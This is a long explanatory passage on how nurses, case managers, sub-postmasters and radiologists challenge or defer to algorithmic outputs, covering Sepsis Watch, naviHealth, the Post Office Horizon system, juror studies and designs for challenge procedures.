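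Nurses at Duke University Hospital in North Carolina had to challenge doctors based on a program's alerts as part of their jobs. The hospital's Sepsis Watch system used deep learning to estimate each emergency patient's risk of developing sepsis within four hours, and updated the estimate hourly. A tablet showed patients as coloured cards, red for those at high risk and black for those who already met the criteria for sepsis. Rapid response nurses, who worked elsewhere in the hospital, watched the tablet. When a red or black card appeared, a nurse reviewed the patient's chart and phoned the senior emergency doctor.

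Duke's developers invited the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish to study how the system worked in practice, and she spent days shadowing and interviewing staff. In *Repairing Innovation*, Elish and Watkins argue that the system disrupted the hospital's social structure and that nurses did most of the work of repairing it. This included managing the professional hierarchy and finding tactful ways to tell doctors about risk scores so that they would listen.

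WIRED's *AI Can Help Patients—but Only If Doctors Understand It* reports that many doctors were not used to taking direction from nurses, and that some responded with indifference or suspicion when nurses relayed the program's warnings. The nurse Dina Sarro said that when doctors asked why the program had flagged a patient, "I wouldn't have a good answer because it's based on an algorithm." The developers had not built in any explanation of individual scores.

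So the nurses built their own case, using an alert as a reason to study the chart and phoning doctors once they could point to symptoms or test results. According to Data & Society's *Disruption and Repair*, they also used what they knew about the team's schedules and asked doctors how they were doing to judge their mood. They learned not to call at certain times of day.

Sandhu, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows*, interviewed eight of the nurses and seven emergency doctors a few months after the launch. One nurse's script for the call began with a greeting and the patient's name, room and risk level. She then mentioned his cough and the tests and antibiotics the doctor had already ordered, and asked, "Are you thinking sepsis?" She included the details to show that she had reviewed the case. This is very close to advocacy with inquiry,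 though the nurses had worked out their approach themselves.

In the terms of the earlier model, the program raised a nurse's estimate of the chance that something was wrong, which gave her a reason to call, but it did little to make the doctor listen. One nurse told Sandhu and colleagues that it would be hard to press a concern with emergency doctors because the nurses did not work alongside them and the doctors did not know who they were. Reviewing the chart herself probably helped a nurse both to judge whether something was wrong and to get the doctor to listen.

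Taking time to prepare for the call was risky because sepsis becomes more dangerous with delay. Nurses often waited for more information to appear in the record before they felt confident enough to call the doctor. If the doctor was busy resuscitating someone, getting through could take another hour or two.

Some of the doctors' resistance was also reasonable. The doctor could see the patient, while the nurse on the phone had only the chart. Doctors said the program missed some serious cases and raised false alarms about others. One complained of getting a call from Sepsis Watch about an hour after every order for blood cultures, which test for infection. If the order raised the score, the warning partly reflected the doctor's own suspicion, and a nurse who took the score as independent support for her concern would have been overconfident in that concern.

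Another doctor called it "a random call at a random time". But the calls, or the expectation of them, may themselves have had an effect. A doctor described imagining the Sepsis Watch nurses upstairs looking down, and said that waiting for their call made everyone more vigilant. This resembles the accountability Mosier's pilots felt, though the hospital may have created the effect unintentionally.

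Not everyone resisted the program. One doctor advised co-workers to trust it because it was probably smarter than clinicians, and one nurse wrongly believed it searched the records for keywords. People who don't know how the program produces a score can invent reasons to follow it as easily as to ignore it.

These accounts come from a few people at one hospital, and four of the 15 whom Sandhu's team interviewed had helped develop the system. They cannot show how often a call changed a patient's treatment, or how often the nurses would have called without the program. Sarro thought the program had ultimately improved the hospital's care of sepsis. The interviews suggest that relaying an AI's output can take considerable social skill. The ventilator study gave little reason to expect this. One difference is that the intensive-care staff could point to a waveform that everyone in the room could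 read, while the Duke nurses were phoning strangers about a score that nobody could explain.

### An AI that speaks for the junior

Speaking up can be risky for the person who does it, and an obvious remedy is to have a machine voice the dissent instead. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, with 96 people in South Korea. They split the participants into 24 groups of four and randomly assigned three members of each group to be seniors and one to be a junior. Each group discussed two business decisions in an online chat, including whom to promote to team leader. The instructions steered the seniors towards a safe choice and the junior towards a bold one. Afterwards, the seniors would decide whether the junior deserved a bonus.

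Each group held one discussion without AI and one with it. In half of the groups, an AI system joined the chat after every eight messages and questioned the majority's view. In the other half, it did the same, but the junior could also send it private messages, which it reworded and posted as its own. The seniors did not know about this channel. The researchers expected the channel to make juniors feel safer, since nobody could tell that a person was behind the objections.

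| Juniors' average rating, from 1 to 7 | No AI | AI raised its own objections | AI also passed on the junior's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychological safety | 4.25 | 4.08 | 3.17 |
| Feeling marginalised | 3.46 | 2.92 | 4.42 |
| Overall experience of the process | 3.79 | 4.92 | 2.92 |

The private channel lowered the juniors' psychological safety, which averaged 3.17 among those who had it, compared with 4.25 among all the juniors when no AI was present. These averages come from only 12 and 24 people, but a statistical model that allowed for differences between individuals estimated the drop at 1.40 points, well beyond what chance would explain. The seniors' ratings barely changed.

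Interviews suggest why. "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it," one senior said, and another felt that the AI's words carried less weight because it wasn't a person. One junior had expected the AI to win more recognition for their opinion, and felt intimidated when it did not. A junior whose idea is met with silence knows that the others may not have understood it. That explanation was less plausible for these juniors, because they had seen three seniors pass over a fluent version of their idea on the screen.

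The design may have encouraged the seniors to do so. The AI objected on a fixed schedule, whatever the group was discussing, so the seniors could not tell from an objection whether anything was wrong. The junior's real concern looked just like the routine ones, which protected the junior's identity but also hid that a colleague meant it. Clinicians would soon respond the same way to a sepsis program that raised an alarm about every patient. The junior's messages could also arrive late, because they had to wait for the AI's next turn while the conversation moved on.

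A junior can be worse off under this arrangement, as the invented numbers from the earlier model illustrate. With a machine's support, the junior had an expected benefit of 30 from speaking and an expected cost of 16, a net gain of 14. Suppose an AI delivers the message anonymously, which removes the whole cost but lowers the chance that the seniors act on it from 0.5 to 0.1. The expected benefit then falls to 6, which is also the net gain.

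That calculation assumes that a secret channel removes the risk of speaking up, but the juniors' ratings give reason to doubt this. Having a secret channel may itself make a junior think that speaking openly is dangerous. Some juniors also worried about who would be responsible if the AI's version of their argument changed the decision, and one found the rewording too formal.

The AI did better when it raised only its own objections. Juniors then felt less marginalised and more satisfied, but no safer. One junior said they no longer felt like the only one who stood out when the AI dissented too. The benefit seems to come from not being alone in disagreeing, as when Rank and Jacobson's nurses could talk to colleagues before deciding whether to give the overdose.

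Neither version of the system is known to have improved a decision. The tasks had no correct answer, so juniors had no mistakes to catch, and the groups chose what the seniors preferred about 80 percent of the time. Lee and colleagues also report that the private channel increased juniors' participation, but the evidence is weak. Juniors with the channel typed more text but did not send more messages, and the increase was not significant after a correction for multiple comparisons. The system ran on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. A newer model would probably argue better, but that might not have helped with seniors who stopped reading once they saw that the speaker was an AI.

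### Noticing that a colleague has gone quiet

An AI could also help by bringing a silent person back into the discussion, as a good captain or surgeon does. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (Wu, Pappu and colleagues, November 2026) tested 18 language models on 240 team tasks. In 30 of them, a teammate who holds a key fact becomes upset and withdraws. To pass, the model has to respond to the teammate's concern, recover the fact and reach the right answer. The researchers scored each model only on tasks it could solve when it had all the facts itself.

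Five leading models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic passed 45 percent of these tests on average. They passed 88 percent of the tests in which a teammate had a key fact but didn't see that it mattered, so they were good at collecting information from willing teammates. In one task, a team combines clues to work out who caused a car crash. All five models named the right driver when their teammates cooperated, but when a teammate went quiet, they were right in only 20 percent of runs.

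Most of the failures seem to have occurred because the models, like Skitka's co-pilots, didn't notice the problem and so could hardly raise it. Across three kinds of task, including this one, the models showed any sign of recognising the problem in fewer than a fifth of their failed runs.

The withdrawn colleague in these tests was a script with fixed lines, and the other teammates were also language models. A real nurse who has gone quiet might give subtler signs, or might not want a program to ask her what is wrong in front of the surgeon.

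The same models did much better when they had to challenge a teammate themselves. Wu and colleagues based another set of tasks on the accidents that gave rise to CRM. In these tasks, a senior teammate becomes absorbed in a minor fault as the main deadline approaches, and the model has to redirect the team in time. The captain of United Airlines 173 was similarly absorbed in a problem with his landing gear. The five leading models succeeded in about 83 percent of these tests. They also passed at least 93 percent of the tests in which a teammate repeatedly pressed them to take an unsafe shortcut.

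## What disagreeing with a machine costs the person who does it

Unlike a language model that contradicts a senior teammate in a test, a nurse who ignores a program's alert may be risking her job, or may think she is. How risky it is for her to disagree depends largely on what her employer has decided should happen after an alert.

### A dialysis patient in Nevada

In Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* (2026), the journalist Hilke Schellmann describes a case from a few years earlier. Adam Hart, a nurse at St. Rose Dominican Hospital in Henderson, Nevada, was helping out in the emergency department when an ambulance brought in an elderly woman with dangerously low blood pressure. The hospital's AI system flagged her for sepsis. The supervising charge nurse told Hart to get her into a room at once, take her vital signs and start intravenous fluids, as the protocol required.

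When Hart examined the woman, he saw a dialysis catheter below her collarbone. He warned that her kidneys weren't keeping up and that a large volume of fluid could end up in her lungs. The charge nurse told him to give the fluid anyway because of the alert, and Hart refused. A physician overheard the argument and ordered dopamine, a drug that could raise the woman's blood pressure without adding fluid.

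The hospital would not comment on the case. A spokesperson told Schellmann that the hospital sees AI as a tool that "supports, not supersedes" the judgment of its staff.

The story ends differently in an earlier account, Euronews' *As AI reshapes patient care, human nurses are pushing back* (2025), where the woman received a slow infusion of fluids after the physician intervened. Both versions seem to rest on Hart's memory. Neither says whether the woman had sepsis or how she fared.

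The program may well have been right about the patient. It flagged a possible infection, and the order for fluids came from a protocol the hospital had attached to that flag. Hart objected to the fluids, so he was challenging a person who relied on a machine and was following a written rule. She didn't need to think the program was clever. If she had let Hart skip the fluids and the patient had died of sepsis, she would probably have had to explain herself, whereas following the protocol needed no explanation.

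Hart did most of what courses on speaking up teach. He stated his concern, explained it and held firm when the charge nurse dismissed it. Under the two-challenge rule, he would next have fetched a third person, but luckily a doctor was within earshot.

### A blood test in Sacramento

Melissa Beebe, a cancer nurse at UC Davis Medical Center in Sacramento, California, also thought an alert was wrong, but she complied. *Nurses vs. AI*, in Becker's Hospital Review, summarises the account she gave to the *Wall Street Journal*. The hospital's system flagged one of her patients for sepsis, and she was sure it had not accounted for his leukaemia. She said that hospital rules required nurses to follow the sepsis protocol after an alert, that she needed a doctor's approval to override it, and that she could face discipline if she was wrong. So she drew his blood, which added to his costs and exposed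 him to a risk of infection, and the test came back negative.

UC Davis described its rules differently, saying that it recommends such protocols but does not require them. It said that a nurse who feels strongly that a protocol makes no sense for a patient should use her clinical judgment and contact the physician, and that nurses do not face discipline for overriding an algorithm unless they do something "blatantly against standards of care."

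In both versions the nurse ends up calling a doctor, but they differ in whether she is asking for permission and what happens to her if she is wrong. The hospital's exception for blatant breaches leaves some doubt about the consequences, because a nurse may reasonably wonder whether ignoring a sepsis alert counts as one. If she believes she will be punished, she has the same reason to comply whether or not she actually would be.

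A negative test doesn't show that the alert was unreasonable. If one such alert in ten is right (an invented figure), nine in ten blood tests will come back negative. A hospital might still want all ten done, because a needless blood test does far less harm than untreated sepsis. Beebe's case is weaker evidence than Hart's that following a program can endanger patients, but stronger evidence of the burden of disagreeing with one, because she gave way even though she was sure of her view.

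Beebe also complained of the opposite error, telling National Nurses United's *National Nurse magazine April-May-June 2024* (2024) that she had sent patients to intensive care without the sepsis warning ever going off. Those errors were easier for her to handle, since she could act on her own suspicion when the program gave no alert. A protocol that starts with an alert penalises a nurse for dismissing a false alarm, but not for worrying about a patient the program has missed.

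Dismissing an alert can also take a lot of time. Elven Mitchell, an intensive-care nurse at a Kaiser Permanente hospital in Modesto, California, estimated that about half of the alerts from a central monitoring team were false, but hospital policy required staff to evaluate every one. He told the union magazine that he could spend close to an hour following up on false alerts, and that he had to call the attending physician and then they both had to write a report. Kaiser told Scientific American that it tests its monitoring tools rigorously and leaves decisions to the care teams. Even if so, the quickest way for a nurse to get through a busy shift can be to do whatever closes the alert.

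People who question a program may also damage their reputations. In 2023 UC Davis introduced the BioButton, a chest sensor that tracked vital signs, in its bone marrow transplant unit. Beebe's union contract allowed her, as a union representative, to request a formal discussion with managers before the rollout. Nurses wanted to know how well the sensor worked on different body types and how fast they had to respond to its alerts. Beebe felt that managers saw them as resistant to technology, a label much like the "complainer" that Milliken's interviewees dreaded.

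The hospital dropped the device after a trial of about a year and said its alerts had no clear advantage over existing monitoring. The nurses had suspected much the same, though the account doesn't show that their questions influenced the decision. Still, the contract gave them a way to raise doubts together about the whole system before any one of them had to defy an alert about a patient.

### What nurses say in surveys

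Hart and Beebe are only two nurses, and journalists found them because they had complaints. Surveys reach more people, but the available ones come from an organisation with a position to defend.

National Nurses United, the largest union of registered nurses in the United States, surveyed more than 2,300 of its members between January and March 2024. In facilities that use a scoring system to predict a patient's outcome, risk of complications or readiness for discharge, 40 percent of the nurses surveyed said they could not modify the scores to reflect their own judgment. In facilities where devices record images and sounds to assess such things as pain and wounds, 29 percent said they could not change the software's assessments.

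The union published these figures while calling for an immediate pause on AI in healthcare and bargaining with hospitals over its use. In its announcement, the union didn't explain how it chose the members it surveyed or what share replied. Nurses with a grievance about software are more likely to answer a survey about it, so the percentages may be well above those for American nurses in general.

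The questions also measure something narrower than the power to override, since a nurse who can't edit a risk score may still be free to ignore it. A hospital may have good reason to lock the score, because it can't check the program's accuracy if staff have changed the predictions. But the nurse still needs somewhere to record that she disagrees and why, or the next person to open the chart will see only the program's score.

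Another of the union's surveys, reported by Becker's Hospital Review, asked directly about overriding algorithms. Of 1,042 nurses, 24 percent said that AI had prompted them to make choices about care or staffing that they believed were against patients' interests. Of those roughly 250 nurses, 17 percent said they could override the algorithm, 34 percent needed permission from a doctor or supervisor, and 31 percent said they could not override it. That last group is about 78 people, or between 7 and 8 percent of all respondents.

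The same sampling problem applies here, and nurses may be mistaken about the rules, as UC Davis implied Beebe was. But the surveys suggest that her belief about needing permission isn't unusual. National Nurses United wants nurses to have a right to override AI when it is clinically appropriate, "without the threat of discipline or discharge." A hospital that says it never disciplines anyone for such overrides would give up little by putting that in writing.

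Some nurses feel no urge to override the algorithm. Jeff Breslin, who has trained nurses for years at a hospital in Lansing, Michigan, told the *Journal* that newer nurses often trust it over their own observations. Other clinicians warned that staff who are penalised for overriding will come to rely more on programs. If they are right, a penalty that at first only keeps nurses from voicing doubts could later make them doubt the algorithm less, because they stop looking for problems themselves.

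### An allowance of 1 percent

Beebe and her hospital disagreed about whether she faced any penalty. At naviHealth, an American company that manages care after patients leave hospital, internal documents set a numerical limit on how far staff could depart from a program's predictions.

Casey Ross and Bob Herman of the health news site STAT investigated naviHealth in 2023, and The Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* reproduces their stories. NaviHealth worked for insurers that sell Medicare Advantage plans, the private alternative to the government's health insurance for older and disabled Americans. Its program, nH Predict, estimated how long each patient would need to stay in a nursing home by comparing the patient with similar people in a database of 6 million. UnitedHealth Group, the largest US health insurer, bought naviHealth in 2020.

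In 2022 the company expected case managers to keep patients' stays within 3 percent of the program's projections. In 2023 it cut the allowance to less than 1 percent. The target applied to all of a case manager's patients together, so ten patients with a combined projection of 100 days could stay no more than 101 days in total.

That leaves very little room to depart from the projections. One case manager had 27 patients on a recent list, and the program had just projected a 17-day stay for one of them. If that was typical, the projected stays totaled 459 days, and 1 percent of that is less than five days. One patient who needed another week of intravenous antibiotics would use up the allowance unless others went home earlier than projected.

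Even a program that was right on average would get conscientious staff into trouble. Suppose the time patients needed differed from the projections by a standard deviation of eight days, an invented but modest figure for people recovering from strokes and broken hips. A case manager who let all 27 patients stay exactly as long as they needed would then exceed the 1 percent allowance about 46 percent of the time by chance.

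Former case managers told Ross and Herman that they could be disciplined and possibly fired for missing the target. Amber Lynch, an occupational therapist, said the company fired her for falling short of performance goals, including the one for length of stay, and for filing documents late. Her case therefore doesn't show what would have happened if she had missed only the length-of-stay target.

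In internal messages from 2021, employees complained that reviewers had cut off payment for patients who, according to their notes, weren't ready to leave, including some who still needed intravenous antibiotics. A supervisor replied that one physician reviewer "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing." Former employees said managers asked whether staff who repeatedly departed from the projections needed retraining.

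The company also trained case managers to use the program to counter objections. If a nurse at the nursing home said that a patient was not safe to leave, case managers were to answer partly by saying that the projection was based on similar patients, adjusted for severity. The training document suggested asking, "Why would this patient be any different?" This question leaves the nurse to prove that her patient is an exception, without requiring anyone to show that the average fits. It is still a fair question when she has an answer and time to give it.

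Several of the former employees thought the program was useful. They complained about how managers applied it, which they said changed when UnitedHealth bought the company. Their accounts allow a rough comparison of much the same program under two managements. The comparison relies on the memories of a few people, most of them anonymous, but it suggests that the pressure came from the organisation.

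UnitedHealth denies most of this. It told STAT that it did not use the tool to deny care or give staff incentives to do so. A spokesperson said that the 1 percent target was one of several measures, and that missing it only led supervisors to look more closely at the reasons. In UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), filed in a lawsuit brought by patients and their families, the company says that its roughly 2,000 care coordinators can approve continued care but cannot deny it. It says that only physicians can deny coverage, and that they do so without relying on nH Predict. Coordinators use the program to help plan patients' discharges and schedule case reviews.

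Both descriptions could be partly true. A coordinator might have full formal authority to approve another week and still hesitate if too many such approvals would count against her at her next appraisal.

Evidence on this may come out in the lawsuit. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) requires UnitedHealth to hand over records on how the coordinators and medical directors who make recommendations about care after a hospital stay are evaluated, paid and disciplined. The records must go back to November 2017, before UnitedHealth's plans began using the program, because the judge considered any change in incentives or discipline directly relevant. She did not decide whether the patients' claims are true, and in August 2026 the two sides were still arguing over pretrial motions.

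### The Post Office and its computer records

The machine in the British Post Office scandal was Horizon, an accounting system that made no predictions. The computer company Fujitsu supplied it, and the Post Office installed it in its branches from 1999. The self-employed sub-postmasters who ran most of the branches had to replace any money that Horizon showed as missing, and the system gave them no way to enter a shortfall as disputed.

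Lee Castleton, who ran a Post Office branch in Bridlington, Yorkshire, called the helpline 91 times as shortfalls he could not explain built up in 2004. The Post Office sued him for about £25,000. He could not afford a lawyer, so he represented himself. In 2007 a High Court judge ruled against him, holding that because Castleton had signed the branch's accounts, he had to show that they were wrong. The legal costs came to more than £300,000 and bankrupted him.

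Castleton raised his concern far more often than any protocol requires, and he raised it with the organisation that was supposed to deal with it. In terms of the model of the decision to speak, he had almost no chance of being heard, and the penalty for persisting was enormous.

Many sub-postmasters later testified that helpline staff had told them nobody else was having such problems. They worked in separate branches and could not easily check with a colleague, as a nurse can on a ward. Those who heard this therefore had little reason to suspect the software, and some came to suspect their own staff or their own arithmetic.

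In December 2019, in a case brought by 555 claimants, Mr Justice Fraser ruled that bugs in the Post Office's Horizon system had caused shortfalls in branch accounts. He described the early version as "not remotely robust". Sir Wyn Williams, who chaired the public inquiry, published the first volume of its report in July 2025. He concluded that some Post Office employees, including senior ones, knew or should have known that the early system could make errors, while the organisation maintained the fiction that its data were always accurate. He estimated that about 1,000 people were prosecuted and convicted, and reported that at least 13 people may have taken their own lives because of the scandal.

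Until 2000, prosecutors in England and Wales who relied on a computer record had to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament repealed that rule, and courts went back to presuming that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence to the contrary.

The presumption makes sense for most records, since trials would be slow if prosecutors had to prove that every phone company's billing system worked, and most do. But a defendant who wants to rebut it needs evidence of a fault, and the Post Office and Fujitsu held the error records that could have supplied it. A sub-postmaster could be certain she had taken nothing and still be unable to show why the figure was wrong.

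Parliament quashed hundreds of the convictions by statute in May 2024 but left the presumption in place. It still applied in January 2025, when the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on whether and how to change it.

Horizon differs from a sepsis program in that the sub-postmasters were defending themselves against an accusation, while Hart and Beebe had to decide what to do for somebody else. With tens of thousands of pounds or their liberty at stake, the sub-postmasters had every reason to speak up. Their own timidity or excessive faith in computers can't explain why they failed to get a hearing.

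### How jurors judge a doctor who overrules AI

Disagreeing with a program that turns out to be right can also count against a person in court. Michael Bernstein and colleagues (2025) tested this with more than 1,300 members of the public, who acted as jurors in imaginary malpractice cases. According to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds*, participants read about a radiologist who had missed an abnormality on a scan, in one case bleeding in a stroke patient's brain. The researchers randomly varied whether the radiologist had used AI, what the AI had found, and whether jurors learned its error rate.

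Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes a follow-up study that appeared in March 2026 and used the same brain bleed with 282 new participants. This time the AI always flagged the scan as abnormal, and the radiologist always concluded that there was no bleed. Some jurors read that the radiologist had looked at the scan once, after the AI flagged it. Others read that the radiologist had looked at it both before and after seeing the AI's result.

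| What jurors read about the missed brain bleed | Share who found against the radiologist |
|---|---|
| **2025 study** | |
| No AI involved | 56% |
| AI missed it too | 50% |
| AI missed it too, and jurors learned its error rate | About 33% |
| AI found it | Nearly 75% |
| **2026 study** | |
| AI found it, radiologist read the scan once | Nearly 75% |
| AI found it, radiologist read the scan before and after | 53% |

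The radiologist made the same mistake in every row. If the five groups in the first study were about equal in size, with some 260 people each, chance could easily explain the gap between 56 and 50 percent, but not the rise to nearly 75 percent. The radiologist got little or no protection when the AI agreed with the wrong reading, but was a good deal worse off after overruling a correct AI.

Jurors who learned the AI's error rate blamed the radiologist less. Bernstein argues that people tend to think of AI as magic, and sympathise more with radiologists who contradict it once they know it makes mistakes. That explanation doesn't quite fit the drop from 50 to 33 percent, because in that version the radiologist had agreed with the AI. The jurors had learned how often the AI's all-clear results are wrong, and if the rate was low, they may have thought it reasonable to rely on one.

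The second study suggests that jurors also care about how the radiologist reached the conclusion. Reading the scan twice cut the share of jurors who blamed the radiologist by about 22 percentage points, even though the patient suffered the same brain damage. A radiologist who forms an opinion before seeing the AI's result is hard to accuse of dismissing that result without looking at the scan. But the second reading takes time, so a department that adopted it would get through fewer scans.

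Grayson Baird, who worked on both studies, said that disagreeing with AI is too risky for radiologists, because anyone who does so and is wrong will have it used against them. When a radiologist goes along with a doubtful flag instead, patients pay for the extra scans and tests that follow. The studies don't measure this, since no radiologist took part. They also leave out the opposite case, in which a doctor follows a false alarm and needless treatment harms the patient, so they don't show whether jurors would forgive that more readily.

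Real juries hear expert witnesses and argue with one another, while these participants read a short description. Most malpractice claims never reach a jury, but lawyers decide whether to settle by guessing what a jury would do, so an attitude like this could affect those claims too.

### When agreeing with the machine looks bad

David Almog, an economist at Northwestern University, found that people follow a program less closely when someone is watching, which is the opposite of what all of this suggests.

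For *Barriers to AI Adoption*, Almog (2025) hired 450 American freelancers through the online marketplace Upwork to sort images into categories. They gave an answer, saw an AI recommendation and could then change their answer. The job paid $10, and 30 percent of the workers would get an offer to repeat it for double the pay, based on ratings from a human-resources specialist. The specialist would see how accurate each worker had been and, for some workers, would also see how often they had switched to the AI's answer.

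Workers whose switching was private changed their answer to match the AI's in 30.5 percent of cases. When the specialist could see them switch, the rate was 26.2 percent, and accuracy fell from 79.1 to 76.4 percent. Observed workers spent about two seconds longer on their first answers, but those answers were no better, and the workers did not get better at telling good recommendations from bad ones.

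They did this even though they knew the specialist had instructions to rate how accurate they would be at the same task with the same AI. In another version, Almog told them he had assured the specialist of their strong track record, but this made no difference.

The workers seem to have worried about looking unsure of themselves. After the task, they chose whether the employer's public feedback on their profile should praise their effort, skill or confidence in their own judgment. When the feedback would also show whether they had used the AI more or less than average, the share who chose confidence more than doubled.

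Their worry had some basis. Almog later rehired some of the workers to rate others, and paid each rater according to how accurate their matched worker turned out to be. The raters still marked people down for using the AI. On average, three extra switches to the AI's answer lowered a worker's rating slightly more than one wrong answer did.

A drop of four percentage points is modest, and sorting images for $10 is very different from working in an emergency department. But unlike the nurses' and case managers' accounts, the experiment used random assignment. It shows that people don't necessarily defer more to a program when an evaluator can see how they use it.

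The difference probably comes from what people think the evaluator wants. NaviHealth's case managers had a target that rewarded staying close to the program, and Beebe believed her hospital required her to follow its algorithm. Almog's freelancers had no such rule and hoped to be rehired for their own ability. A direct test would give only some workers a target for agreeing with the AI, and would vary who could see what they did.

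The same person can face pressure both to follow an algorithm and to overrule it. Almog cites a study by Yang and colleagues in which physicians thought less of a colleague's clinical skills when that colleague relied on generative AI. A radiologist may lose some standing with colleagues like these for following the program on a difficult scan, or may later have to justify overruling it to a jury.

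## Adapting a challenge procedure to machine outputs

Someone under pressure both to follow a program and to overrule it may do better to ask somebody else to settle the doubt before doing either. Structured challenge protocols give juniors that option when they disagree with a human senior. They combine a trigger, agreed wording, a senior who must answer and a route for escalation, and a decent workplace also protects the junior afterwards. Each of these parts has to change for advice from software, mainly because many programs cannot take an objection into account.

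### NASA's proposal for automated teammates

In their 2018 proposal for extending CRM to automation, Shively and colleagues considered what each skill that airlines teach would mean for a pilot working with software. Several of their ideas could form part of a challenge procedure.

Communication between the pilot and the software should go both ways. The software should show its reasoning and level of confidence, and the pilot should be able to enter facts the software lacks. If a passenger falls ill, for example, the pilot may know more about the hospitals near each airport than the software suggesting where to land. A proposed "scratch pad" would let the pilot enter a plan and see the predicted fuel use, arrival time and risk.

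They also proposed working agreements, which settle in advance who does what. Software might follow a route by itself until it detects a possible hazard, and then have to ask the pilot before continuing. Another idea comes from existing crew practice, in which a pilot states an intention, such as "I intend to turn right", a colleague confirms that it fits the plan, and both check that it happens. If software announced its next step this way, the pilot could object before anything changed.

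The researchers offered no data on whether any of this makes flights safer. They worried more about pilots who ignore software than about pilots who obey it. They reasoned that fear doesn't keep software from speaking up, so the difficulty is getting the human to listen. They asked what could replace a touch on the shoulder when a pilot is not paying attention. They wanted pilots to monitor the software and examine its logic, but they gave no steps for a pilot who has done that and still has a doubt, but isn't sure enough to overrule the software.

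Automation at the time typically could not evaluate a pilot's suggestion or give reasons for its own. Language models can now do both, but this helps less than one might hope because GPT-4.5's fluent explanations of wrong answers led many students to abandon correct ones. A program's reply to a challenge may contain facts worth checking, but a person should judge whether the challenge was right.

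### When to challenge, and what to say

A procedure for challenging another person starts when someone has a doubt. People who rely on a program may never doubt its output, so they also need other triggers for a challenge. Telling them to verify every output is too broad an instruction, and a prompt to do so made no significant difference to Skitka's crews.

A more promising trigger is any difference between the output and a judgment the person has already made. *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine* (Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma, 2026) discusses a rule of this kind that Kempt and Nagel proposed in 2022. If a diagnostic program contradicts the physician in charge, a second physician has to give an opinion. The first physician does not have to decide whether her doubt is strong enough to bother anyone.

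This works only if she forms her own view before the program's answer influences it. Liu and colleagues describe an experiment in which Buçinca and colleagues gave 199 people AI recommendations. Screens that forced people to think harder about the recommendations reduced over-reliance, compared with screens that only explained them. People liked the demanding screens less, so a hospital might reserve them for decisions that could do serious harm.

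A hospital can also list the kinds of patients for whom it has reason to distrust a program. If the sepsis protocol in Nevada had listed dialysis as a reason to stop and ask, Adam Hart would not have had to argue that his patient was an exception. The procedure should also cover missing alerts, so that a nurse who is worried about a patient with a low score can challenge the score.

Hospital AI policies may be written for problems other than a doubtful output. Mount Sinai's *MSHS AI Implementation and Use Policy* (2025) gives staff at a group of New York hospitals the right to override any AI decision and tells them to report problems to a supervisor. It lists policy violations, data security breaches, and harmful or deceptive uses. An implausible score for one patient from an approved program does not clearly fit any of these.

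The wording of a challenge also serves a different purpose. A program can't take offence, so the wording is meant to inform whoever has to settle the doubt, who may be on another floor and know nothing about the patient. That person needs to know what the program recommended, what contradicts it, what the caller is doing in the meantime, and how soon they must decide. A nurse might say, "The program recommends a litre of fluid. She's on dialysis and short of breath. I'm holding the fluid, and I need a decision in ten minutes."

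She could begin more gently by asking whether the program had the relevant fact, for example, "Does the score take her dialysis into account?" This question has a definite answer and can be asked without accusing anyone, which may help if a senior doctor is relying on the score.

Joyce, Economou and Silcox (2026), in *AI Safety in Health Systems*, suggest a thumbs-down button for outputs that look wrong or strange. If many people press it, the hospital may discover a fault in the program. But pressing it doesn't help the nurse's current patient unless somebody reads the report in time.

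### A named person to receive the challenge

When the program can't respond to a challenge, the procedure has to name a person who can. Naming a department works poorly, because everyone in it can assume that a colleague is dealing with the message, and the nurse does not know whom to chase. If one named person is responsible, others can see when she is late.

The Kansas Health Institute's *Companion to the AI Use Policy Template for Hospitals* (2026) also calls for the contact for AI errors to be a named role, "not just a department." The hospital lists the names and phone numbers of the person in that role and a deputy in an appendix, which it can update without revising the policy.

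*Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* (Underwood and Beech, 2026), from a British hospital trust in Doncaster and Bassetlaw, leaves more of the procedure open. It requires an agreed process for flagging concerns about the output of any AI product, and tells employees to email concerns about AI systems to the information-governance team. Email suits a question about patients' data, but a nurse receiving a patient by ambulance needs someone who will answer the phone.

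An escalation route needs a way around anyone who is already part of the dispute. KHI's example route, "charge nurse, then CMO" (chief medical officer), would have sent Hart back to the charge nurse who had ordered the fluid. Whoever chose the program may also be inclined to defend it. Joyce and colleagues recommend that the team overseeing a program should, where possible, share no members with the team that put it into use.

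Challenging a machine output may also require two kinds of knowledge, because a doctor who can examine the patient may not know how the program produced its score, and a data scientist who does may not know what the patient needs. Duke Health, which runs the hospital where nurses relayed Sepsis Watch alerts, gives each AI system a clinical owner and a model owner. Liu and colleagues warn against sending every difficult case to the same specialist, because the team then depends on that person being available.

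### Escalating the doubt and protecting the challenger

A trainee who gets no proper answer from a surgeon tries again more firmly, but repeating an objection to a fixed risk score won't change the score. A chatbot may give a different answer when asked again, but that alone is no reason to trust the second answer more. The user should check a fact, such as an odd blood-pressure reading, and then go to the named contact. If the problem could affect other patients, the contact needs to reach somebody who can switch the program off.

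KHI's guide gives that power to the chief medical officer when a program threatens patients' safety. KHI's *AI Use Policy Template for Hospitals* (2026), a set of optional clauses that hospitals can adapt, also sets deadlines. If an AI system may have harmed a patient, staff file a report and tell the charge nurse immediately, and the chief nursing officer must be told within an hour. At Mount Sinai, a committee investigates reports and may suspend the program while it investigates.

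These steps mostly concern events that have already happened. A nurse in the middle of a disagreement also needs to know what to do while she waits. Pozzi and colleagues illustrate this with a hypothetical 75-year-old man who has a small clot in his lung and a history of internal bleeding. A program recommends a full dose of blood thinners, but his doctor prefers to watch him closely. Calling in a second doctor could delay treatment, and that doctor might recommend a third option.

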